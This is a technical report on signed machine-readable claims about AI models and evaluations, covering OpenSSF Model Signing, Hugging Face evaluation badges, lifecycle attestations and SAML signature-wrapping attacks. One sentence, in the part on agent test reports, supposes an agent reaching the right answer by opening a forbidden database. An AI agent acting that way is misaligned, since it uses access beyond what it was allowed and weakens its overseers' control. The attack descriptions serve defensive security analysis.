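# Attacks on signed machine-readable claims about AI models and evaluations

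## What a signature on a claim proves

A signed claim about an AI model is a machine-readable statement with a digital signature that ties it to an identified party. The statement might list the model's files, describe how a developer trained it, or give its score on a test. Developers, evaluators and model hubs (websites such as Hugging Face, where people download models) have begun to publish such claims. The older practice is the model card, which is documentation that a publisher writes about its own model. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) note in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* that readers have to take a model card at face value, because nothing prevents the publisher from lying in it.

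A signature does not prevent the publisher from lying. Attackers have long exploited the gap between what a signature proves and what people or programs assume it proves. Most published attacks target older signed formats, but the AI formats have the same parts: signed content, an encoding, a key, a signer, a subject, a date, some evidence, and someone who reads the result.

In this report, a *claim* is a statement about a model or an evaluation that can be true or false. An *attestation* is a machine-readable claim signed by an identified party, the *signer*. The *verifier* is the software that checks the signature and the conditions attached to it. The *reader* is the person or program that then acts on the claim.

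### Digests, keys and certificates

A *hash function* takes input of any length and returns a string of bits of fixed length, called the *digest*. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal agencies, says that nobody should be able to find an input that gives a digest chosen in advance, or two different inputs that share a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, returns a 256-bit digest. Files with equal digests must exist, since there are more possible files than digests, but finding a pair by brute force would take around 2^128 attempts, so in practice changing a file changes its digest.

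A model is usually a folder of files, some very large. The signing tool that Meiklejohn and colleagues built goes through the folder in alphabetical order and can split large files into one-gigabyte chunks, C₁ to Cₙ. It hashes each chunk, joins the hashes end to end and hashes the result, which gives H(H(C₁)‖…‖H(Cₙ)). For Llama-3.1-405B, whose files total about 2,276 gigabytes, hashing took about 32 minutes on a large server, and signing added about 0.6 seconds.

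Signing needs a *key pair*: a private key, which the owner keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. With RSA and ECDSA, two widely used algorithms, the signer computes the digest H(m) of a message m and signs it with the private key sk to produce the *digital signature*, σ = Sign(sk, H(m)). The verifier recomputes H(m) and runs Verify(pk, H(m), σ) with the public key pk. The check succeeds only if the message is unchanged and the signature was made with the matching private key, so someone who has seen the signature but lacks that key cannot make a valid one for a different message.

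A signature alone does not establish the signer's name. Anyone can quickly generate a key pair, and NIST gives the example of a person who signs a message with a valid key and claims that the signatory was the President of the United States. A *certificate* is a record that links a public key to its owner's name. A *certification authority*, a party that the verifier already trusts, signs the certificate after seeing proof of identity. The authority should also make applicants prove that they hold the private key. Otherwise, someone could register another party's public key under their own name and take credit for whatever that party had signed.

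Certificates can last for years, but those from Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, last about ten minutes. A developer makes a new key pair, logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft, and receives a certificate that ties the key to that account. The developer no longer needs the private key after signing, so there is no long-lived secret to guard.

### One record, from writing to reading

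Suppose an evaluator called Alder Lab tests a model and publishes the record below. The lab, the benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and the numbers are invented.

| Field | Value | What a valid signature leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Subject digest | SHA-256, 9f2c…41ab | Whether the lab tested the files that have this digest |
| Benchmark and version | HarborQA 2.1 | Whether the lab used the whole of that version, unaltered |
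| Score | 83.4% correct | Whether the run produced this number |
| Test settings | Five worked examples in the prompt, no tools, one attempt per question | Whether these settings applied throughout, and whether others mattered |
| Evaluator | Alder Lab | Whether the signing key belongs to Alder Lab, which the certificate has to show |
| Date | 12 March 2026 | Whether the test took place on that day |

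The lab first writes the claim. *Software attestations*, a page from the software supply-chain security project SLSA, calls the thing a claim is about the *subject* and what the signer claims about it the *predicate*. In this record, the digest identifies the subject, and the other fields belong to the predicate. The record contains no model name, so a reader who knows the model as "Larkspur-8B" got that name from somewhere else. in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a widely used layout for such records, makes the name optional and matches subjects purely by digest.

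A program then *encodes* the fields as bytes, typically in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The signature will cover those bytes, and one extra space changes the digest. Some formats therefore use canonicalization, which rewrites a document into one standard form before hashing it, but canonicalization has a history of flaws. Next, the lab *signs* the encoded record and puts the record and signature in an outer structure called an *envelope*.

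The envelope can be sent without a secure channel, for example through a hub, a mirror site or an email attachment. The signature check works equally well on a copy stored for a year.

During *verification*, the software traces the certificate back to an authority it trusts, checks the signature over the record, and compares a hash of the model files on the reader's disk with the subject digest. A stranger's record could pass all these checks, so the reader also has to specify what to accept. GitHub's *gh attestation verify* command, for instance, requires the user to name the account or repository the attestation should come from. Rules about which signers, claim types, subjects and dates to accept make up the reader's *verification policy*. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), an industry group paper, advises consumers to check the signer's identity against that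 policy before anything else. It also recommends verifying right after download and, ideally, again just before loading the model.

Only then does someone *read* the claim and act on it, perhaps by choosing this model over another.

A valid signature protects all six fields equally. If anyone changes 83.4 to 88.4, or version 2.1 to 2.2, the check fails. The signature doesn't protect anything outside the signed bytes, such as the file's name, the page that displays the record, a green badge beside it, or the title under which a hub lists the model.

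A signature protects a claim against change but not against error. NIST's *Digital Signatures* lists two assurances: the claimed signatory signed the information, and nobody modified it afterwards. If the true score was 38.4% and an employee swapped two digits before signing, the signature would protect the wrong score. C2PA, a coalition that maintains a standard for signed histories of photographs and video, says a valid credential shows that the provenance data is well-formed, untampered and from a signer on a known trust list, but involves no judgement that the data is "true".

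### Three types of claim

The Coalition for Secure AI sorts claims about models into three types, each ending in the phrase "as attested by identity A".

An *integrity claim* ties a model to a digest. A developer signs the digests of its released files, and anyone who downloads the files can check whether they are the ones the developer signed. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, using a model-signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF).

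A *provenance claim* states the process and inputs used to make a model. A company might sign a statement that it fine-tuned a base model on a dataset, identifying each by its digest.

A *property claim* is a claim that the model has some property. The coalition's example is a test score on a benchmark dataset. Alder Lab's record is a property claim.

The types of claim differ in how much a reader can confirm alone. Anyone with a copy of the files can recompute a digest in minutes. Confirming a score requires running the test again, with the questions, the settings and enough hardware. Provenance claims are usually the hardest to confirm for an outsider, who has no access to the training data or the training run. Meiklejohn and colleagues call model signing a first step because, on its own, it gives users no information about what a model does or how it was made.

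In the older practice of signing a bare file, according to SLSA, the signature conveys a single bit of information, and the developer and whoever checks the signature must agree beforehand on what it means. It might mean "we made this" or "this is fit for use", and each additional meaning requires another set of keys. An attestation states the meaning in the signed text, so the signature only has to identify the attestation's author.

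### The claimant model

If a signature cannot establish that a claim is true, the reader needs another reason to believe it. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends the claimant model, in which the producer signs its claims. The reader decides whether to trust the signer's identity, then checks the signature and, if it is valid, believes the contents. If a claim turns out to be false, the reader trusts the signer less from then on.

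When someone verifies a signed claim, their belief in it comes entirely from their initial decision to trust the signer. The cryptography extends that trust to the claim without increasing or reducing it.

The coalition draws on earlier work at Google. Trillian's *Claimant Model*, a text that accompanies Google's software for public logs, sets stricter requirements for a usable claim. The claimant must sign it, it must be falsifiable, and people must be able to understand what it asserts without further context. "Larkspur-8B is safe" clearly fails these requirements. "83.4% on HarborQA 2.1" comes closer, but without the test settings nobody could say what result would contradict it, so the signed record should include them.

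One signed record can also contain several claims that need different checkers. Google TrustFabric's *The Claimant Model* gives the example of a phone maker's signed software update. The maker's own security team can check that the update's hash appears in the release log and that its version number is unique, while an outside security company analyses the update for malware. Similarly, anyone with the files can match the digest in Alder Lab's record, but only someone who can rerun the test can check the 83.4% figure. If the lab keeps the questions secret, nobody outside the lab may be able to do that.

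The model's weak spot for evaluations is that readers can withdraw trust only after someone has discovered a false claim and told them. On the web, Trillian explains, a domain's owner can recognise a wrongly issued certificate, and browser makers can then drop the authority that issued it. But domain owners first needed a way to see which certificates existed, so engineers added *transparency logs*, public append-only records in which later changes or removals can be detected. The coalition's paper leaves each reader to decide which signers to stop trusting, as browser makers do on the web. A signer who registered an identity last week has very little to lose under this arrangement, unlike one with a reputation to protect.

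Trillian distinguishes between acting on a claim immediately, with others checking it later, and waiting until someone has verified it. It suggests more caution when the possible loss is greater. Someone choosing a model for a weekend project can reasonably take Alder Lab's word, but a hospital probably should not.

### Spoofing and misreading

Two kinds of failure recur in the published attacks, and they need different remedies.

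*Spoofing* happens when a reader accepts a claim that the signer did not make. For example, a program displays 95% under Alder Lab's name, but the lab never signed that claim. The cause may be a bug in the verifier, a missing identity check or a stolen key, and engineers can often fix it.

*Misreading* happens when a reader takes a genuine claim to mean more than it does. For example, a lab signs a claim that its model scored 83.4% on a specific benchmark with specific settings, and a buyer concludes that the model is reliable for legal advice. Changing the cryptography would not help, because every check gave the right answer.

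Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes how people overinterpret the results of AI-text detectors in a similar way. They go from "this passage resembles machine-generated text" to "a machine produced it", then to "this student used AI", and finally to "this student broke the rules". Each step needs evidence that the previous one does not supply. Schnell adds that a valid signature on a provenance record does not establish that the recorded history is true or complete. With a benchmark, people might go from a model's score on one test to its ability in the field, and then to its fitness for a product, but the signed record contains only the score.

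A lie falls under neither heading. If Alder Lab signs a score it made up, the lab did make the claim and the reader has understood it correctly, but the claim is false.

### Four adversaries

How much an attacker can do depends mostly on what the attacker holds.

**An outsider with one old signed document** can do the least. Alder Lab's record is public, so anybody can save a copy. Without the private key, this person cannot change the record without invalidating the signature, or sign anything new. They can only present the genuine record in a new setting or after it has gone out of date, or exploit software that mishandles it.

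A distributor of files, such as a hub or a mirror site, controls what reaches the reader. The Coalition for Secure AI writes that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. That holds for readers who verify the signature and know which signer to expect. Signing does not stop a distributor from passing on one attestation and withholding another. Many models have also had no signature to check. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite findings that fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used the hub's own signing feature. They also report 1,681 leaked access tokens for the site, which could have given outsiders some of a distributor's power by letting them upload files under other people's names.

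An intruder in the signer's systems can obtain technically valid signatures. transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* describes a thief who steals a phone maker's key and sends a malicious update to one targeted user. The signature verifies on the user's phone, and nobody else sees the update. An intruder who tampers with a model before the developer signs it may not need the key, because the developer will then sign the corrupted file. Insiders sometimes interfere at that stage. The press reported in October 2024 that ByteDance had fired an intern for interfering with a training run. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends signing as early as possible, with one attestation at the end of training and another at publication.

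A signer needs no technical skill to lie, because the key is its own, the certificate is in order and every check succeeds. The signature still gives a reader evidence to show a third party that this signer put its name to this score. The publisher of an unsigned model card, by contrast, can quietly edit the page. A signer caught lying has one obvious defence left, to blame an intruder. The signature alone cannot settle that dispute, because it would be valid in either case.

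## Signed formats for AI models, evaluations and provenance

Alder Lab can choose from several existing formats, but none fits its record completely. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which NVIDIA and IBM use, covers a model's files but has no field for a test score. Hugging Face has a format for scores, but its cryptographic token is optional. Other projects have designed formats for a model's components, training data or outputs.

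### OpenSSF Model Signing

OMS began as a tool from an OpenSSF working group that included engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The group released version 1.0 in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). That June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) presented the tool's signature format as a standard that other software could follow.

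An OMS signature is a separate file, usually called model.sig, kept beside the model's files. The signer therefore does not have to alter the model, and the same method works for every model format. The signature file has four layers.

The innermost layer is a list of the model's files, with a path and a digest for each. The signer puts one signature on the whole list rather than signing each file separately. Otherwise, as Red Hat explains in *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), users could combine files from different releases, such as the weights from one and the configuration from another, and all the signatures would still be valid. Hubs often offer a model in several file formats, and the Coalition for Secure AI points out that the separate digests let someone who uses only one format check just those files.

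The list goes into an *in-toto statement*. *OpenAPI type definition of SLSA*, a schema by the GitHub user mlieberman85 (2023), has four required fields: a marker that identifies the document as a statement, the subject, the predicate type and the predicate. Software uses the predicate type, an identifier, to determine how to interpret the predicate. For Alder Lab's record, it would identify a test result. In an OMS signature, it identifies a model signature, so a program looking for test results should ignore that signature.

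Published descriptions disagree about what the subject of an OMS statement is. The tool's introduction, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), describes a list of subjects, each giving one file's path and digest. The GitHub user ralphbean, in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, describes a single root hash for the whole model. An evaluator such as Alder Lab could copy a root hash into its own attestation, but with separate file digests it would have to decide which files to name.

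A *DSSE envelope* (Dead Simple Signing Envelope) holds the statement and its signature, and has its own rules for encoding the signed bytes. The Coalition for Secure AI prefers DSSE because it is simple to implement, but considers two more elaborate standards, PKCS#7 and COSE, a better fit for complex workflows.

The outermost layer, the *Sigstore bundle*, adds what the verifier needs to check the signature. This is the public key if the signer used an ordinary key, or the chain of certificates leading back to a trusted authority if they used a conventional certificate. If the signer used the Sigstore service, the bundle contains the short-lived certificate and an entry from Sigstore's transparency log, which let users check the signature long after the certificate has expired, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains. Every OMS signature comes in a Sigstore bundle, even if the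 signer never contacted the Sigstore service.

The user has to specify which signer or key to expect when verifying a model, since the tool has no default. Red Hat demonstrated verification on one of IBM's Granite models. It succeeded on the original folder and failed with a mismatch error after Red Hat deleted a configuration file.

An early bug in the tool's command-line scripts undermined this check, although it did not affect the cryptography. When verification failed, the scripts could also print that it had passed and exit with the success code. Automated deployment systems often check only the exit code, so one that relied on it could have loaded an altered model. According to Sigstore's *Releases* page, version 1.0.1 fixed the bug. The same release restored support for signatures from before version 1.0, because some were already in production use, by reproducing the old version's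 behaviour "bug for bug". Version 1.1.0 added a warning for some older signatures and a recommendation to sign the model again.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA began signing its NGC models a month before version 1.0 came out. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that the company signs each version just before publication and shows a "Signed" badge on the model's page. Its example is a page for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. Users check the signature against NVIDIA's certificate, so it shows that NVIDIA published these files, but not that they match what Meta produced.

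NIM, NVIDIA's software for running models, automatically compares downloaded files with their expected checksums. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate step that users carry out with other tools. A checksum catches a damaged download, but an attacker who can replace both the file and the checksum will get past it.

IBM signs its Granite models, though its *Granite trust, safety and security* page calls signing an experimental feature that may change in incompatible ways, and it has already changed once. For Granite 4.2 and earlier, users tell the verification tool to expect an IBM email address confirmed by IBM's login service. For version 5.0 onwards, they use a certificate from the commercial authority DigiCert and compare its fingerprints with those on IBM's page. A verification policy written for the older models would reject the newer ones,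 which might tempt a hurried administrator to turn the check off.

Hubs could also sign models when people upload them. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Google's hub, Kaggle, which signed each model under the uploader's Kaggle identity with no extra work for the uploader. The aim was to help users distinguish Meta's models from those uploaded by an impostor. The hub would need to control which accounts may sign for Meta, because the signature only shows which account uploaded the files. Hugging Face had no such feature when ralphbean wrote, but one was on the OMS roadmap.

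### Model cards and scores

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, call an unsigned model card a disclosure rather than a verifiable credential, because nothing cryptographic ties the deployed model to the one the card describes. A signature over both the card and the model's digest would create that tie, if someone checks the deployed files against the digest.

OMS does not yet have predicate fields for model cards or evaluation scores. Sigstore wrote in its introduction to version 1.1.1, released in October 2025, that it intends to store model card information in the predicate "in the future". The release notes up to that version list no such field, and IBM's instructions for its older models still use that version. Maruseac and colleagues also marked the format's section for custom fields as awaiting support. In April 2025, Red Hat described the format as already flexible enough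 to hold any metadata. The layout allows this, but the tool does not yet support it.

Some people involved think scores should stay out of the model signature. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean argues that each kind of claim should have its own, separately signed attestation. New claims, such as security scans and audits, keep arriving after release, and each addition would break the model signature if it covered the file that holds them. But with separate attestations, anyone who passes the model on can remove one without invalidating the model signature. ralphbean says readers who need a certain attestation should require it in their verification policy.

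Separate attestations seem the better choice for test scores, because the evaluator is often a different organisation from the developer and may run its test months after release, when it could not add anything to the developer's signature. ralphbean's answer has a limit, though, because a policy can require an attestation the reader knows to expect but cannot reveal a bad result the reader has never heard of.

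ralphbean also sketches how this would work in a company. A security team downloads a signed model, checks the developer's attestations and adds one of its own. A quality team doesn't rely on the scores in the model card, so it runs its own tests and attaches a signed test result. Before the model goes into use, a program checks for valid signatures from both teams. Alder Lab could publish its score in the same way today, as an in-toto statement with a test-result predicate. The remaining difficulty is that readers' software would need to understand the lab's predicate.

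Package registries, the sites from which programmers download software libraries, already use different formats for the same claim. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, found that npm, the main registry for JavaScript, stores two attestations for each version published with provenance. One describes how the package was built, and the other confirms that the registry published it. npm designed the second before in-toto had a standard type for releases, so npm's format and in-toto's now both exist for the same claim. PyPI, the registry for Python, has a third, a publishing predicate of its own. If each evaluator designed its own predicate for scores, a program that compares scores would need separate code to read each one.

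Nesbitt notes that PyPI's rules allow people to add attestations after a file is uploaded, so anyone who collects them has to recheck files they have already processed. The problem would be worse for evaluation results, because people keep testing popular models for years.

### Hugging Face's evaluation files

Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, a documentation page for a feature still in development, describes small text files that hold evaluation scores in a folder of the model's repository. The site displays these scores on the model's page and collects them into a leaderboard for each registered benchmark. Alder Lab's record would look roughly like this if HarborQA were a registered benchmark.

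| Field | Status | Alder Lab's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark dataset | Required | HarborQA |
| Task within the dataset | Required | The main task |
| Value | Required | 83.4 |
| Dataset revision | Optional | The hash for version 2.1 |
| Date | Optional, with the time of the upload as the default | 12 March 2026 |
| Source | Optional, but needs a link if present | The lab's test logs |
| Notes | Optional | Five examples, no tools, one attempt |
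| verifyToken | Optional | None, if the lab used its own computers |

The fields do not include a digest of the model. A score is linked to a model because the score's file is in that model's repository, and the owner can replace the model's files later. The benchmark's version and the test settings are optional, although they can change a score considerably. In *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, the EvalEval Coalition, which collects evaluation results, gives the example of LLaMA 65B. Its reported scores on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, include both 63.7 and 48.8. A reader with only the required fields could not explain the difference.

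Anyone can submit a score for any model on Hugging Face by proposing a change to the model's repository. The site shows a "community" badge on the score while the proposal is open. Once the owner accepts the change, the score no longer meets the condition for that badge, even if a stranger supplied it. The "leaderboard" badge only links to the benchmark's dataset, and the "source" badge only links to logs or another outside page.

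A score gets the "verified" badge if its verifyToken, which Hugging Face describes as "cryptographic proof of auditable evaluation", is valid. According to Hugging Face, the badge means that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face Jobs, the company's computing service, with Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework. This condition does not require anyone other than the developer to start the run or examine the result, although the EvalEval Coalition describes these results as "independently verified".

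Hugging Face's page does not explain what the token contains, so readers cannot tell from the page whether the token covers the score, the model version, the dataset version and the test settings. They would also need to know which key signs it and how someone outside Hugging Face can check it. Depending on the answers, the badge could mean that this exact model got this exact score, or only that some evaluation ran on the company's servers. Without these details, readers are relying on Hugging Face to have checked the right things.

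An older token, also called verifyToken, had a similar purpose. In *Add verifyToken field to verify evaluation results*, a Hugging Face bot called autoevaluator offered to add the token to a model's existing results. The token was meant to show that the company's automatic evaluator had produced those results. The bot asked the model's owner to accept the token so that the results would stay marked as verified on the leaderboard. Its message did not describe this token's contents either. Software that looks for a verifyToken could therefore find tokens from two evaluation services.

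"Verified" has another meaning on EvalEval's own site. Its collection, launched in February 2026, holds about 229,000 results for more than 22,000 models. A score gets a verified checkmark if an organisation submits it through its own Hugging Face account. The checkmark identifies the submitter, while Hugging Face's badge describes how the test ran, but someone who sees both might reasonably assume they mean the same thing.

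### Manifests, bills of materials and lifecycle records

The C2PA standard for photographs and video can also describe models. A C2PA *manifest* contains separate statements about a file, called assertions, such as who created it or which tool edited it. The signer signs a further record that lists the hashes of these assertions. C2PA calls this record a "claim", a narrower use of the word than in the rest of this report. The Coalition for Secure AI mentions C2PA manifests as another way to list a model's files and refers readers to Atlas, a project from Intel Labs. The coalition recommends OMS instead, because C2PA has more features than model signing needs.

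An *AI bill of materials* is an inventory of what went into a model, such as its training datasets, the model it was based on and the software it needs. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, come from ordinary software, where companies use them to find products that contain a faulty component. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, objects that these formats document a model's origins without cryptographic verification. This is true of an unsigned inventory, but a producer can put the inventory inside a signed in-toto statement, as ralphbean proposes.

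In *AI-BOM at Admission*, Mikhalev (2026) configured a cluster, a group of servers that run software together, to read a model's CycloneDX inventory before deployment. The cluster rejected a properly signed model because of the licence listed in its inventory. A signature check alone would have let the model in. The rule still relies on the inventory being accurate, since a false entry listing a permitted licence would have passed.

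Sharif's own proposal goes much further. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, and it would link a chain of attestations from the training data to each answer a model gives:

1. The developer hashes every training document and combines the hashes into a single root hash, which it signs. It can later prove that a particular document was in the collection without revealing the others.
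2. The developer signs the model's weights together with the hash of the training-data attestation.
3. Someone who compresses the model, by storing its numbers less precisely, signs a record of the original, the compressed copy and the error in each layer.
4. The company that runs the model signs a record that ties a new key to this deployment.
5. The deployed system uses that key to sign each answer, along with a hash of the user's request.

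An auditor could start from one answer and follow the hashes back to the training data. If every signer were honest, this would expose a provider that quietly switched to a cheaper model. But a dishonest provider could sign the expected model's hash while running another. Sharif's draft includes a field for hardware evidence, which could make that harder.

The training-data record has a similar limit. Sharif lists false licensing claims among the threats, but the record relies on the developer's own statement that all the documents are properly licensed.

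The chain has no evaluation stage where Alder Lab's score could be recorded. The draft is one person's submission, not an adopted standard. It is dated March 2026 and was due to expire on 2 October, since IETF drafts last at most six months.

### Test reports for AI agents

*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) proposes a common format for testing AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. An agent returns its final answer, a list of the tools it used and a summary of evidence about its decisions. The test can grade each of these separately, so an agent that gets the right answer by opening a forbidden database can still fail.

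The reports from these tests are unsigned, and Wattamwar and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who handles one could edit it. They plan to add hashes of the test definition, the agent's version and the model identifiers, plus a separate signature over the report. This would tie a result to a specific test and agent, which Hugging Face's required fields do not do. They also plan a mode that hides the expected answers from the developer but lets the software check them, so that nobody can tune an agent to the test.

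These are plans for a young project. Wattamwar and colleagues have a working implementation, but they have not yet shown that it catches more faults than grading the final answer alone, and it has had no large-scale use outside their own testing. The agent under test also supplies its own summary of its decisions, a weakness in the evidence that a signature would not fix.

### Signatures and regulation

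Some companies are interested in signed records because they expect to have to show regulators what they did. The Coalition for Secure AI predicts that organisations will need cryptographic proof of compliance as AI rules become more specific, and it suggests generating regulatory reports directly from signed records. Such a report would repeat any false claim in those records and give it the authority of an official document.

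In their April 2026 survey of five jurisdictions, Otsuka and colleagues list some rules on AI-generated content. For the EU, they list a code of practice and the transparency obligations in Article 50 of the AI Act, which they date to August 2026. For China, they list labelling rules from September 2025. A label that identifies an image as AI-generated may be signed, but it contains no information about how the model performed in a test.

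Sharif argues that lifecycle attestations would help companies meet the AI Act's articles on record-keeping, transparency and cybersecurity, but cites no article that requires signatures.

### The formats compared

| Format | What the signature covers | Signer | Subject | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMS | Paths and digests of files | Usually the publisher | A model's files | All models NVIDIA publishes in NGC; IBM's Granite models, as an experimental feature; a prototype on Kaggle |
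| in-toto test result | The score and any settings the signer includes | Any evaluator | A model, by digest | Proposed by ralphbean for use alongside OMS; package registries use in-toto for other claims |
| Hugging Face evaluation file | Not explained for the verifyToken; nothing without one | Apparently Hugging Face | The model whose repository holds the file | Live on the site for registered benchmarks, but still in development |
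| C2PA manifest | Assertions about a file's origin and history | The creator or the software used | Usually a photograph or video | Established for media; Intel Labs' Atlas for models |
| CycloneDX or SPDX inventory | The list of components, if someone signs it | Usually the producer | A model and its components | Common for ordinary software; Mikhalev shows a use for models |
| IETF lifecycle draft | Training data, weights, compressed copies, deployments and answers | The developer and the company running the model | A different subject at each stage | An individual proposal |
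| ECP report | Nothing yet | None yet | An AI agent | Mostly its authors' own testing |

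## Signature wrapping, where the part checked is not the part used

A verifier must determine which bytes a signature covers. This is easy with OMS because the envelope holds one block of content and the signature covers all of it. XML is an older text format that stores data in nested tags. Its signature standard lets the signer cover only part of a document, so the signature has to point to that part. In a *signature wrapping* attack, the attacker adds a forged part to a signed document. The verifier follows the pointer and approves the genuine part, but the application then uses the forged one.

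Most of the evidence comes from SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language), an XML format that tells a website who has logged in. SAML is much older than the AI formats, but its messages are also signed statements about a subject, in this case a person. When an employee opens their company's expenses site, for example, the site sends their browser to the company's *identity provider*, a login service. This service checks the password and signs a statement, called an *assertion*, containing the username and an expiry time. The assertion returns to the site through the employee's browser, where the employee can edit it, so only the signature prevents them from replacing their username with their manager's.

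### How an XML signature points to its content

Older signed formats hash a whole document once and attach the signature to it, as Somorovsky, Mayer and colleagues explain in *On Breaking SAML* (2012). An XML signature works in two stages. An XML document consists of *elements*, tagged blocks that can contain other elements, and an element can have an ID. To sign an assertion A with the ID 123, the identity provider does the following:

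1. It puts the assertion into canonical form and hashes it, which gives the digest d = H(C(A)).
2. It writes a short record R, which contains the pointer "#123" and the digest d.
3. It signs the canonical form of that record, σ = Sign(sk, H(C(R))).
4. It puts R and σ together in a signature element, often inside the assertion itself.

The signature covers the record directly and the assertion only through the digest. To check the assertion, the verifier finds the element with the ID 123, leaves out the signature element, recomputes the digest and compares it with d. The verifier also checks σ against R. Both checks must succeed, and the d used in the comparison must come from the record that σ covers.

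The pointer contains an ID but no location. If someone moves assertion 123 elsewhere in the document, the verifier still finds it, the digest still matches and the signature is still valid. But the website's code may select an assertion by position, such as the first one in the message. A forged assertion in that position does not need a valid signature, because the verifier never checks it.

### The 2012 tests

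Researchers had written about wrapping since 2005. According to Trail of Bits' *SAML* (2026), a security company's case for retiring the format, it was the 2012 study that tested the theory in practice. Over 18 months, Somorovsky and colleagues examined 14 SAML frameworks and services. They found critical wrapping flaws in 11, including Salesforce, an IBM security gateway and OpenSAML, the library behind the Shibboleth login system. The Java version of OpenAthens had a cruder fault, checking the signature only if the message contained one, so an attacker could delete it. Only Microsoft's SharePoint 2010 and the open-source project SimpleSAMLphp withstood every test.

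The attacker needed only one signed assertion from the identity provider. Anyone with an account could get one by logging in normally, and encrypting the connection didn't prevent this because the attacker was at one end of it. An expired assertion also worked, because the website read the expiry time from the forged assertion instead. Even the weakest of the four adversaries described earlier, an outsider with one old signed document, could therefore log in as somebody else.

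All 14 products divided the work between a signature module and a claims module, which read the username and other details. Typically, the claims module received the whole document plus a yes or no from the signature module. In the wrapping attacks, the "yes" was correct because the document contained a properly signed part, but the claims module applied it to whichever assertion it read.

### Defences that failed

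Signing the whole message, so that no unsigned space remains for a forgery, does not reliably prevent the attack. Somorovsky and colleagues broke three products that did this. Signing a whole XML message means signing its outermost element. An attacker can place that element inside a larger document with a new outermost element, and the signature will still point to the original by its ID.

OpenSAML's developers had anticipated wrapping. Their library compared the ID in the signature with the ID of the assertion in use, and it rejected any document in which two elements shared an ID. The second check relied on another library, which had a bug that let duplicate IDs through in places where SAML permits arbitrary content. The verifier and the application could then pick different elements with the same ID. The verifier picked the first match when using the C++ version of the other library and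 the last when using the Java version.

Salesforce responded to the study by accepting only messages with a single assertion. The researchers tested this fix by hand, found no way around it and at first considered it secure. A few months later, their new automated tool got around it by hiding the genuine assertion in a field that normally holds a web address. Salesforce then added another countermeasure that stopped all the researchers' attacks, but it did not reveal how the countermeasure worked.

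SimpleSAMLphp instead copied each assertion into a separate structure, confirmed that the signature inside pointed to that same assertion, and checked the signature there. It then read the login details only from the copy it had checked. An attacker could still add a forged assertion to the message, but the application would never use it.

### Two parsers in one check

GitHub stopped using ruby-saml, a SAML library for Ruby, in 2014. It was considering using the library again when a serious login bypass in it became known in October 2024, so it first invited selected researchers to attack a test system. According to GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* (2025), an outside researcher known as ahacker1 and a member of GitHub's security team both noticed that ruby-saml read the document with two different parsers, REXML and Nokogiri, during a single signature check.

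Two parsers can read the same document differently, which is known as a *parser differential*. Both researchers managed to write documents in which REXML found one signature element and Nokogiri found another. Ruby-saml then made two comparisons:

- It hashed the forged assertion, which Nokogiri had found, and compared the result with a digest that REXML had found. The attacker had calculated that digest, so the two matched.
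- It checked a genuine record, which Nokogiri had found, against a genuine signature value that REXML had found. These matched as well.

The forged assertion E passed the digest check, H(C(E)) = d′, where d′ is the attacker's digest. The signature check, Verify(pk, H(C(R)), σ), also passed. But d′ was not the digest in R, so it was unsigned. An attacker with any one valid signature from the identity provider could therefore log in as anyone.

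Ruby-saml had already extracted the record R to check the signature. GitHub points out that if the library had also taken the digest from R, it would have been secure in this case, even with two parsers.

The flaws are catalogued as CVE-2025-25291 and CVE-2025-25292. Fixing them took four months. Eight days after the first working attack, GitHub's researcher found a second one that made the planned fix useless. The maintainer released version 1.18.0 on 12 March 2025, keeping both parsers because removing one would have broken other software that used the library.

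The security company PortSwigger had found similar flaws independently. Its *SAML roulette* (2025) describes a *round-trip* attack, which exploits the way the library parses a document, saves it as text and parses it again. Saving could change the structure of a carefully written document, so that the genuine assertion came first on one reading and the attacker's on the next. PortSwigger advises developers to use the same library for parsing and validation, and to avoid saving and re-reading untrusted data.

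PortSwigger's attack also required less of the attacker. *The Fragile Lock* (PortSwigger, 2025) calls a signed assertion "a big requirement", because identity providers rarely expose signed assertions and most websites accept each one only once. The attack instead used other documents signed with the same key. Many identity providers publish signed descriptions of their own service, and one of these was enough to gain administrator access to GitLab, a platform for software projects, without an account. Somorovsky and colleagues had found the same weakness in 2012 in the OneLogin toolkit, which accepted a signature over any content from the identity provider.

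### Hashing an empty string

ruby-saml was patched in version 1.12.4 as well as 1.18.0. Version 1.12.4 rejected malformed documents and those with a feature that the earlier attacks had used, but it still had two parsers. In December 2025, PortSwigger showed that the two could still interpret well-formed documents differently. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66567* (2025) attributes the resulting login bypass to an incomplete fix for CVE-2025-25292.

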